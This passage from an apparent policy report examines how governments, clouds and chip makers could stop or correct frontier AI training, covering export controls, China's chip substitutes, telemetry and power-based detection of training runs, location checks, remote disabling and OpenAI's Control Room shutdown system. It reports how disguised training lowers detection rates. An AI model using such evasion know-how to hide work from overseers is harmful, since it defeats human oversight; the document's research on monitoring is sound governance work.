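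The rule also covers changes in use after export, and it adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Overseas data centres must identify their end users, much as in Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme. The rule is the closest any government has come to making clouds act as correction points for foreign developers, although it is meant to preserve an American lead and applies whether or not a model is dangerous. The threat of future restrictions works best on data centres that want more American chips, because an owner content with its current chips would lose less by ignoring it.

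### How far the substitutes have come

China's progress varies greatly between layers of the supply chain:

| Chinese substitute | State in late 2026 | Volume supply |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's chip manufacturing | Mass production at 7 nanometres | Now, but nothing finer than about 5 nanometres before 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Enough for about 240,000 Huawei chips a year | Growing fast through 2028 |
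| Immersion DUV machines | About five a year | Mid-2030s |
| EUV machines | A prototype that has made no chips | Late 2030s |

SMIC makes advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. To print fine patterns, it has to expose the same layer several times, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this lead through 2030.

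CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI. Chinese memory is about two generations behind the best. *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic and predicts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for the latest memory by 2028 and for AI chips in 2027 or 2028. The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a supply chain can be independent and still produce very little.

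Chipmaking machines will take China the longest to develop. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate that China will reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s for immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water, and in the late 2030s for EUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion machines a month after that forecast. This is earlier progress than the forecast dates alone would suggest, but it does not refute the forecast, which concerned commercial scale. The target is five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

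Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was working on EUV lithography (WinFuture, 2026, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*). ASML's machines took about 13 years to get from this stage to high-volume production. China may be faster because it knows the approach works and can spend heavily. If China took half as long, it would reach high-volume production around 2033.

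Huawei hopes to need EUV less by stacking two layers of circuits on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. AI chips are much harder because of their size. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, the share of working 800-square-millimetre chips would be:

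0.7^(800/137) ≈ 12%

If Huawei stacked chips without testing them first, both layers would work in about half of the phone chips and less than 2% of the large ones. Nvidia also expects to stack its chips, probably from 2028 and with a much finer process.

Chinese developers may move to domestic hardware before it is as good as foreign hardware. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. It now plans a large order of Huawei chips for a data centre of about one gigawatt, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

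### Did the controls preserve the gap or create a rival?

Supporters of the controls point to China's small share of compute and its difficulty making fast chips. Critics reply that the controls have given Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, whose products American and Dutch officials cannot withhold. Futurum estimates that Huawei's AI chip revenue rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the resulting argument for exports, which is that selling better American chips to China would deny Huawei a market.

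The strongest evidence for supporters of the controls is that China is furthest behind in EUV machines, which it has never been able to buy, and has done better in packaging, where it can still import many of the tools. Lithography is also the hardest of these technologies, so some of the difference would exist without the controls. But TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use EUV machines, and SMIC would almost certainly have used them too if it could have bought them. The controls therefore probably account for much of the gap in manufacturing.

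When Washington relaxed the controls in 2025 and 2026, Beijing restricted purchases of the H20 and then held back the H200. If the controls were the main reason for building a second supply chain, as critics argue, Beijing should have welcomed the American chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, if the figure is right, equal more than half of the compute that Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips. King's College London points out that in 2017, five years before the broad chip controls, Beijing already had a national plan to lead the world in AI.

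The controls may still have affected Beijing's plans. Beijing had seen Chinese companies lose access to TSMC, so it had good reason to distrust a new offer of chips, especially one that could end after the next election or dispute. Chinese technology companies wanted the H200s, so the refusal was a political choice. The evidence suggests that lifting controls in 2026 would not have stopped the second supply chain, but it does not show whether China would have built one as quickly if the controls had never existed.

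Huawei's output in 2027 should help show which view is right, because its stock of foreign memory will be gone. If production falls back towards what Chinese memory can support, the earlier growth depended heavily on foreign parts. If production keeps growing without those parts, the second supply chain is further along than Epoch AI thinks. Analysts will need to know where the memory came from as well as how many chips Huawei sold.

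Both views can be right, because the controls may preserve a large gap for the rest of this decade but leave ASML and TSMC with less leverage in the 2030s. They will also lose some leverage before China catches up. If Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 without foreign memory, that will be only 1% of Nvidia's output but nearly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. That could be enough for a single dangerous project, which the five governments in the table could not stop by withholding chips, so they would need Beijing's agreement.

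### What carries over to a developer at home

It is much easier to deny chips to a company than to a country. OpenAI could design its own chip, but it could not plausibly build a replacement for TSMC and ASML. China can put state money into trying, and its new state venture fund for advanced technology alone is worth around $138 billion. An American developer also cannot retaliate by cutting off rare earths, as China can. TSMC and ASML, at least, are therefore less likely to lose their leverage by refusing an American developer than by refusing China.

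Political resistance carries over more directly to domestic restrictions on AI developers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied for months before Washington allowed H200 sales, and industry protests helped end the worldwide licensing rule. Nvidia had billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake. A domestic restriction on a large developer would threaten more of Nvidia's and the cloud companies' revenue, and the developer could shift its investments, go to court and appeal to the same officials. Export controls at least rest on a settled legal power over foreign trade. Apart from the contested order against Anthropic's two models, the US government has no record of using that power to correct an American developer.

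The controls also had an easier goal than stopping a dangerous training run, which requires cutting off one developer almost completely, and quickly. They aimed to keep China behind on average, so they could succeed even if some chips got through. The evidence on speed is discouraging. Chinese companies stockpiled memory before the ban and used it for more than a year afterwards, and they rented chips abroad for four years before the US government restricted the practice. There is no public case of a chip control interrupting a particular training run.

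A Chinese developer cannot regain access to Nvidia's best chips by making its models safer, so the controls push it to look for substitutes and give it no reason to cooperate. In a domestic measure, a supplier or government could avoid this weakness by promising to restore an American developer's supply once the developer fixed a specific problem. Fixing the problem would usually be cheaper than finding new suppliers.

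## Technical tests: what a cloud or chip maker can see and stop

A supplier has to know what a developer is doing with its chips before it can stop a training run, or restore compute once the developer has fixed a problem. Cloud companies can already estimate how much compute a customer uses. Researchers can usually tell from a chip's power use and activity whether it is training a model. But none of these measurements shows whether the model is dangerous.

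### What a cloud sees without reading the data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies in 2023 and 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers to find out what they already record.

| Information | Examples | Do clouds collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, payment details | Yes |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Whole cluster | Power, network traffic between machines | Yes |
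| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do |
| The work itself | Code, data, model settings | No |

Cloud providers collect technical data mainly to keep their machines working, since one faulty machine can hold up a large training run. CoreWeave says its Mission Control software continuously checks the chips, machines and network in a cluster, including how long the chips take to exchange results. When a reading crosses a threshold, the software can automatically take a machine out of service. One CoreWeave customer is a large AI lab training frontier-scale models, so cloud providers already use tools to monitor machines and take them out of service at this scale, though for reliability.

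### Estimating the compute in a training run

The rough estimate that a cloud can make from a customer's bill is a simple product:

operations = number of chips × rated speed × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which they say would reach about 10²⁶ operations. This was the reporting threshold in the Biden administration's executive order on AI. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed, so the formula gives:

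60,000 × 989 trillion × 7.8 million × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

The example is therefore on the generous side, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold in that time.

The cloud provider knows exactly how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, but it has to estimate their utilisation. At 25% utilisation the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 50% it would be 2.3 × 10²⁶. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double either figure. Counters inside the chips, memory traffic and power readings can narrow the range. Even a rough estimate easily distinguishes a frontier developer from an ordinary customer.

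The bill is less useful for telling one frontier developer's projects apart. It gives only an upper limit on the size of any single run, because the customer may be using the chips for several things at once. That limit is now very high. If Anthropic used all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre for one run at 34% utilisation, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

### Telling training from other work

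A cloud provider would need a classifier to tell training from serving if a developer had agreed to stop training but could keep serving its users, because both kinds of work run on the same chips. It doesn't need one to find out that OpenAI trains models, since that is public.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether AI training can be detected using only readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and how busy the processor is. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Some runs trained AI models, some ran finished ones, and others did unrelated work such as scientific computing or cryptocurrency mining. A classifier that learned from some of the runs correctly identified whether others were training runs 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9%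 of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest.

A 3% error rate is a problem if training is rare. If 10 of a cloud's 1,000 jobs were training runs, the classifier would flag about 40 jobs, and about 30 of those would be false alarms. Heim and colleagues raised the same concern about earlier classifiers with 95% accuracy. A provider could reasonably question a customer about a flagged job, but the flag alone would be weak grounds for cutting off service.

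A chip can also be measured from the outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the model.

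Outside inspectors would rarely get that close to the chips, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tries to detect training from the power use of a whole data centre. During training, the chips all calculate together, then exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Power use rises and falls with each cycle. Because the timing drifts as parts heat up or slow down, the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows.

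A day has 288 such windows, so at that rate a data centre with no large training run would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day, which cut false alarms to 0.1% of runs.

All three teams also tested disguised training, which was harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's detection accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. Kimpson and colleagues still caught at least 87% of runs over a day under the best disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled or more than tripled the compute needed for the same result.

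These results are encouraging, but none comes from a frontier data centre. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues' method detects a regular cycle, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger it. However, a real frontier run may be easier to detect than a small test, because few other jobs keep tens of thousands of connected chips busy for weeks.

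A customer renting chips cannot change the cloud provider's power readings, but a company with its own data centre, such as Google, Meta or SpaceX, controls the software that reports its power use. A cloud provider therefore could not monitor these companies in the same way, and an inspector would need tamper-resistant chips or a separate meter.

Classifiers may also become less useful as training changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many tasks and the developer uses the results to improve it. Generating these attempts uses the chips in much the same way as answering users.

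### What the measurements leave out

Amazon found the flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5 by testing the model, and a power meter could not have revealed it. Compute is still a useful guide to which models deserve testing, because new abilities tend to appear first in models that take the most compute to train, but someone then has to test them. Lu points out that the US Commerce Department's 2024 draft reporting rule did not explain how to determine whether a model might help with cyberattacks, and left the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

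Encryption further limits what a cloud provider can see. Providers have long encrypted data in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing decrypts and processes the data inside a protected part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot read, and customers can keep the encryption keys themselves. According to Lu, Amazon's staff can maintain its confidential systems only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

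Under confidential computing, the cloud provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and a power meter outside the machines still works. Confidential computing therefore hides the nature of a model much better than the size of its training run. It also makes it harder for the provider to switch off one dangerous model without disrupting the customer's other work.

Heim and colleagues describe how the same protected hardware could certify that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, while keeping the model secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully shown this to work in ordinary commercial use. Even if it works, the certificate's value would depend on how well the test measures safety.

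### Location checks, usage reports and remote disabling

Chip makers could build some controls into the hardware, and the US Congress is most interested in checking where exported chips are. In one method, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away:

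200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

A slow reply reveals much less, since an ordinary network delay could explain it.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports mandatory tracking, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry out such tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Both claims could be partly right, because tracking chips for a customer who wants the information is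 easier than tracking them for a regulator when the owner objects.

The proposed law is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0, according to Legis1. An August 2025 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required each chip to have a location-verification mechanism before export. The Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version allows other methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that a year is too long and that audits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

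As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that it would be one of three chip bills in the Senate's annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. The act is probably one of them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the final text.

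Nvidia also announced an expansion of its export-control programmes on November 30, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026).

The act would do little to correct an American developer. It covers chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them, and most of the leading American developers' compute is in the United States. It would also establish only where a chip is, so a chip in an approved data centre in Norway could be training a dangerous model without breaking the rule.

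Mechanisms that report what chips do, or switch them off remotely, would be more relevant. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters on each chip that count clock cycles or other signs of activity. Researchers have also proposed chips that need a valid licence to keep working, so a regulator could stop them by refusing to renew the licence.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
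|---|---|
| Cloud monitoring of power, chips and network | In use |
| Activity readings on Nvidia chips | In use, but they go to whoever runs the chips |
| Confidential computing | In use, at the customer's choice |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Announced in December 2025 as a tool for customers |
| Software that recognises training | Research prototype |
| Detecting training from a data centre's power | Tested in simulation |
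| Mandatory security checks for exported chips | Proposed in the Chip Security Act |
| Tamper-resistant usage reports | Proposal |
| Remote disabling through licences | Proposal |

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that building location checks into chips would create new weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The objection is stronger against remote disabling, because an attacker who broke into that system might be able to shut down thousands of chips rather than just learn where they are. Nvidia opposes kill switches altogether. A cloud provider can already close an account without any such feature, so the case for disabling chips remotely is strongest where the developer owns the data centre.

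### Whether training still needs large data centres

All of these measures work best if frontier training stays at a few large sites. But some groups have trained models over the internet on computers in different countries. Prime Intellect, a startup, trained INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about 1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Covenant-72B, another such model from early 2026, has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens.

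Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token, so Covenant-72B needed:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but only about 0.5% of 10²⁶, a level leading developers have already passed. At 34% utilisation, Colossus 1 could do the same arithmetic in about 84 minutes. Training over the internet is growing, but on this evidence a frontier developer still needs large data centres.

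A developer does not necessarily need to train a model in a single data centre. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres in 2023. If a developer rented data centres from different companies, more than one of those companies might have to act to stop a training run.

### How quickly each actor can stop something

OpenAI has built the fastest shutdown system with a published response time. *Control Room* describes software that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The software covers models producing training material, taking tests or processing data. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. It is one of several safeguards, including the sandboxed research environments described in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

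| Action | Time to take effect | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI uses Control Room | Within 35 seconds of the decision | A research model's output |
| Google suspends Railway by mistake | At once | The customer's account |
| Anthropic obeys the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Under five hours | Two models |
| Amazon suspends Parler | About a day after notice | Hosting for the whole service |
| SpaceX uses its ordinary exit from the Anthropic contract | About four to six months from December 2026 | The compute it supplies |
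| TSMC refuses new orders | Five to eight months | Growth in compute, while installed chips keep running |

The 35 seconds start only after OpenAI decides to act, so Control Room does not help if OpenAI does not believe there is a problem. A cloud provider is more independent, and Google's mistake with Railway shows that a provider can close an account almost instantly. But no cloud provider has published how long it would take to suspend a customer as large as OpenAI.

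How much a delay matters depends on the danger. If a cloud gave 24 hours' notice before stopping a training run on all of Colossus 1, the run could perform another 8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 8% of 10²⁶. That would rarely turn a safe model into a dangerous one. But if a model were already breaking into other companies' computers, a day could be far too long.

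## Plans and forecasts: sovereign clusters, new clouds and developer-owned data centres

More companies and governments will probably own large AI data centres in 2030 than do now, which would give a developer more alternatives if a cloud provider refused to serve it. But most of the new owners are buying the same chips as existing owners, and much of the capacity they have announced has not been built yet.

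### Capacity that is running and capacity that is not

Nscale is an extreme example of the gap between plans and working data centres. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reports that the company had about 25,000 chips running in 2026 and nearly 289,000 active or under contract. It puts Nscale's capacity at 831 megawatts. At roughly two kilowatts a chip, 25,000 chips need about 50 megawatts, so most of that capacity was probably empty or under construction. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* compares $103 billion of contracts with second-quarter revenue of just over $100 million.

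Some of these plans will fail for reasons unrelated to demand. In September 2025 Nscale announced a data centre in Loughton, England, that would have 23,040 Nvidia chips for Microsoft by early 2027. British grid officials then told the company that they could not supply enough power until the 2030s, and Microsoft cancelled (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*). Nscale has also had cooling leaks, regulatory trouble and a fire at a site in Norway.

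Even if a project goes well, building an ordinary data centre takes 24 to 36 months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*, although prefabricated ones can be ready in months. A developer that lost a supplier this winter could turn only to capacity already running or nearly finished.

### New clouds and their lenders

Anthropic signed contracts with three young cloud companies in August 2026. The largest, with Nscale, is worth about $45 billion over six years. According to Kobie (2026) in *Reports*, it covers 460 megawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in West Virginia, starting at the end of 2027. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) reports that Lambda's $35 billion contract depends on a site in Texas that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing. Stanciuc (2026), in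 *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, reports that Volta signed a six-year, $10 billion contract only days after launching.

Anthropic has good reason to buy computing capacity from almost any supplier. Patience, a technology analyst, cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure for ChatGPT was 37%.

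These contracts could also weaken Anthropic's largest supplier. SpaceX provides 52% of what Anthropic's four largest suppliers charge on average each year. Nscale and Volta would add about $9 billion a year to a total of $71 billion:

37.2 / (71.4 + 7.4 + 1.7) ≈ 46%

SpaceX alone could then no longer remove half of this supply, at least measured in dollars. But Nscale's capacity will not arrive before the end of 2027, and SpaceX may have ended its contract by then.

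The contracted capacity may not arrive at all. According to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), Nscale still has to raise at least $30 billion to build the site, has delayed its stock market listing until 2027, and could lose the contract if financing or construction falls behind schedule. Cape Fear Advisors found that Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain the financing. Lambda is in a worse position because it missed a deadline for leasing its data centre, which, according to Patience, allows Anthropic to end the contract. Koopman's *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still discussing a second $45 billion deal with Nscale in October.

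Neoclouds mostly buy chips with borrowed money, and lenders are comfortable lending when a neocloud has a contract with a large customer. In August, Nscale closed about $3 billion of loans, secured on its assets, for sites in Texas and North Carolina (Nscale, 2026). Lambda borrowed about $1 billion to buy Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease (Stanciuc, 2026). Volta has a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan, which Forkast describes as shifting risk from the startup to the bank. A neocloud that cut off its main customer over safety might therefore be unable to repay its loans, so these companies look like weak correction points even when they control a lot of hardware.

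Many of them may not survive. In October Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that live off AI data centres, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. Musk's own company competes with them for customers, but the bond market is also worried. The unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the strongest neoclouds, yielded about 15% in November. Suppose safe bonds pay 4% and bondholders recover 40% of their money after a default. The yield would then cover a yearly risk of default of:

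(15% − 4%) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 18%

Investors also want a reward for bearing risk, so they probably expect fewer defaults than this. Nvidia, which has helped neoclouds get started, is becoming more careful too. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that its support would be "disciplined and selective" and would apply only to clouds that already had financing and working capacity.

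If a neocloud fails, its lenders will want someone to run its chips, and the most likely buyers are hyperscalers and developers. As an extreme case, if the five hyperscalers had absorbed every small owner at the end of 2025 in proportion to their own size, the effective number of data-centre owners would have fallen from about 7.9 to 5.2. That is still more than the effective number of developers (4.5).

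### Developers that lease buildings and chips themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic can also do without a cloud company by leasing a building from one firm and getting chips from another. The separate prices show how much of a cloud bill is for the chips.

| Deal | What the developer gets | Cost per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Nscale | Building and chips | About $16 million |
| Anthropic and TeraWulf | Building with power connection | About $2.4 million |
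| Hut 8 and an unnamed developer | Building with power connection | About $2 million |

*Anthropic signs $19 billion AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (Mullick, 2026) describes a 20-year lease for roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. On December 1, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed frontier developer. *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the project's size as about 200 megawatts and its target completion date as the second quarter of 2027.

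Anthropic calls its version of this approach Anthropic Direct. It secures the buildings early and waits to commit to chips until its needs are "more certain". Most of these chips are Google's TPUs, which Anthropic leases from a company set up to borrow money and buy them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, with about $35.5 billion of debt in three classes and data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt.

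This arrangement adds several companies that could in principle refuse Anthropic, but the one that owns the chips probably does little except collect rent and repay lenders, so nobody there would be able to judge a model. The landlord could cut the power, which would be fast but crude, though the lease presumably forbids this while Anthropic pays. The arrangement also removes the company best able to act, an outside cloud provider that runs the machines and controls access to them.

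Anthropic's reliance on one chip supplier may grow. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips to peak in 2027 and Broadcom's share to exceed 70% by the end of the decade. Broadcom could then withhold more than half of Anthropic's new chips by itself, and so could Google as long as those chips are TPUs. AMD also plans to supply two gigawatts of its chips, but its agreement still depends on price and financing terms.

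OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In January 2026 it announced a lease for a planned 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, would build and operate the site. OpenAI also expects large deliveries of its own chip to begin in 2027. Each step replaces a cloud provider with a supplier that has less day-to-day control, though OpenAI still depends on outside companies.

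Anthropic could afford to go further and own its hardware. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. If Nscale needs at least $30 billion for 460 megawatts, $81.3 billion would buy at most about 1.2 gigawatts at the same rate, not much less than Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025. No cloud provider could stop a developer that owned its data centres and chips, just as none can stop Meta or SpaceX.

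### Government-backed clusters

In October 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three public cloud regions (groups of data centres that anyone can rent from), and none offered AI chips. It now plans one of the largest AI campuses in the world. The 2023 figures come from *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which counted the regions of six cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered.

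Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and AI chips in 101 of those regions, across 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of the 101. Of the nine regions that offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. They call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and countries whose chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". Seventeen countries had at least an A100, the generation before the H100, and 13 had only the older V100. Most of the world is "Compute Desert", with no public cloud AI chips.

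The census is three years old, did not count the chips in each region, and left out Google's TPUs and private data centres. It is still useful because it distinguishes where chips are from who owns them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a government can enforce rules on data centres in its territory more easily than on those abroad. But the chips in most of the 30 countries belonged to American or Chinese companies, so the host government and the owner's government might both claim authority over them.

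Governments that want more control are now sponsoring their own clusters. The table gives the plans largely as the sponsors described them in 2025.

| Project | Planned size | Planned start | Chips | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, on a 5-gigawatt campus | First 200 megawatts in 2026 | Nvidia | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 | First sites in 2026 | Nvidia, AMD and others | Humain, with partners such as Amazon |
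| EU gigafactories | About 100,000 chips each | Not fixed | Probably mostly Nvidia | Public-private groups |
| Campus near Paris | 1.4 gigawatts | 2028 | Nvidia | A venture that includes Mistral, a French AI developer |
| Stargate Norway | 230 megawatts, then 290 more | 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 | Nvidia | Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group |

G42, an Emirati technology company, is building Stargate UAE and will own it, but American companies will run it and OpenAI will be its main user. If OpenAI were training a dangerous model there, the US government could order OpenAI or Oracle to stop, much as it could in Texas. If G42 or another Emirati developer took over the machines, the United States would need the UAE's cooperation to stop training there quickly.

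Washington also controls export licences for the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The UAE had also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, like the similar GB200, each allowance equals roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Both companies need many more chips for their plans, so they have a strong reason to keep Washington satisfied. The announced conditions do not cover the safety of the models that customers train, but the department could add safety conditions to later licences.

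Humain comes closer to being an independent owner. It belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and intends to run data centres itself and rent them out. One planned customer is xAI, now part of SpaceX. A developer refused by American clouds might ask Humain for capacity, but Humain would risk its next licence by helping a company that the US government wanted to stop.

The European projects could be more independent. The US normally requires no licence to export AI chips to EU countries, and European companies would own and operate some of the data centres. With chips similar to the GB200, one gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 1. Mistral could also become a frontier developer with its own data centres, adding one more company to persuade. But the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement later, and Nvidia could refuse further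 sales.

Stargate Norway is mainly another cloud with American customers. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that OpenAI would be its anchor customer. Norway's government could order the site to close, but Nscale and Aker would find it hard to refuse OpenAI, the customer that justified building it.

### Forecasts of who will have the compute

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. It assumes that yearly growth slows from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, largely because ASML can make only a limited number of EUV machines. As a check, it estimates that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could make enough chips between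 2026 and 2031 to use 390 to 430 gigawatts.

The forecast divides compute by location:

| Region | Share in 2031 |
|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% |
| China | About 15% |
| Europe | About 5% |
| Rest of the world | About 11% |

Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 before falling again. Its data centres grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with 37% of that in France. This forecast assumes that companies and governments complete most of what they have announced, which looks optimistic after Loughton. The forecast for the rest of the world depends even more on announcements. The largest plans in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 gigawatts.

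Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing capacity, because its chips do less with the same power. Its share is already 11% in gigawatts, compared with about 5% in H100-equivalents. The shares also don't show who owns the data centres. If Microsoft builds in Portugal, Europe's share rises but the number of owners stays the same.

Epoch AI asks how much of the world's compute the largest developers will use. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If both developers kept up that pace from a starting share of 20%, their share after *t* years would be:

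20% × (4/3)^*t*

In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, if the two developers' compute kept quadrupling each year, their share of AI compute would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Once they had no other users left to displace, continuing at that rate would require the whole industry's spending to more than double annually. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

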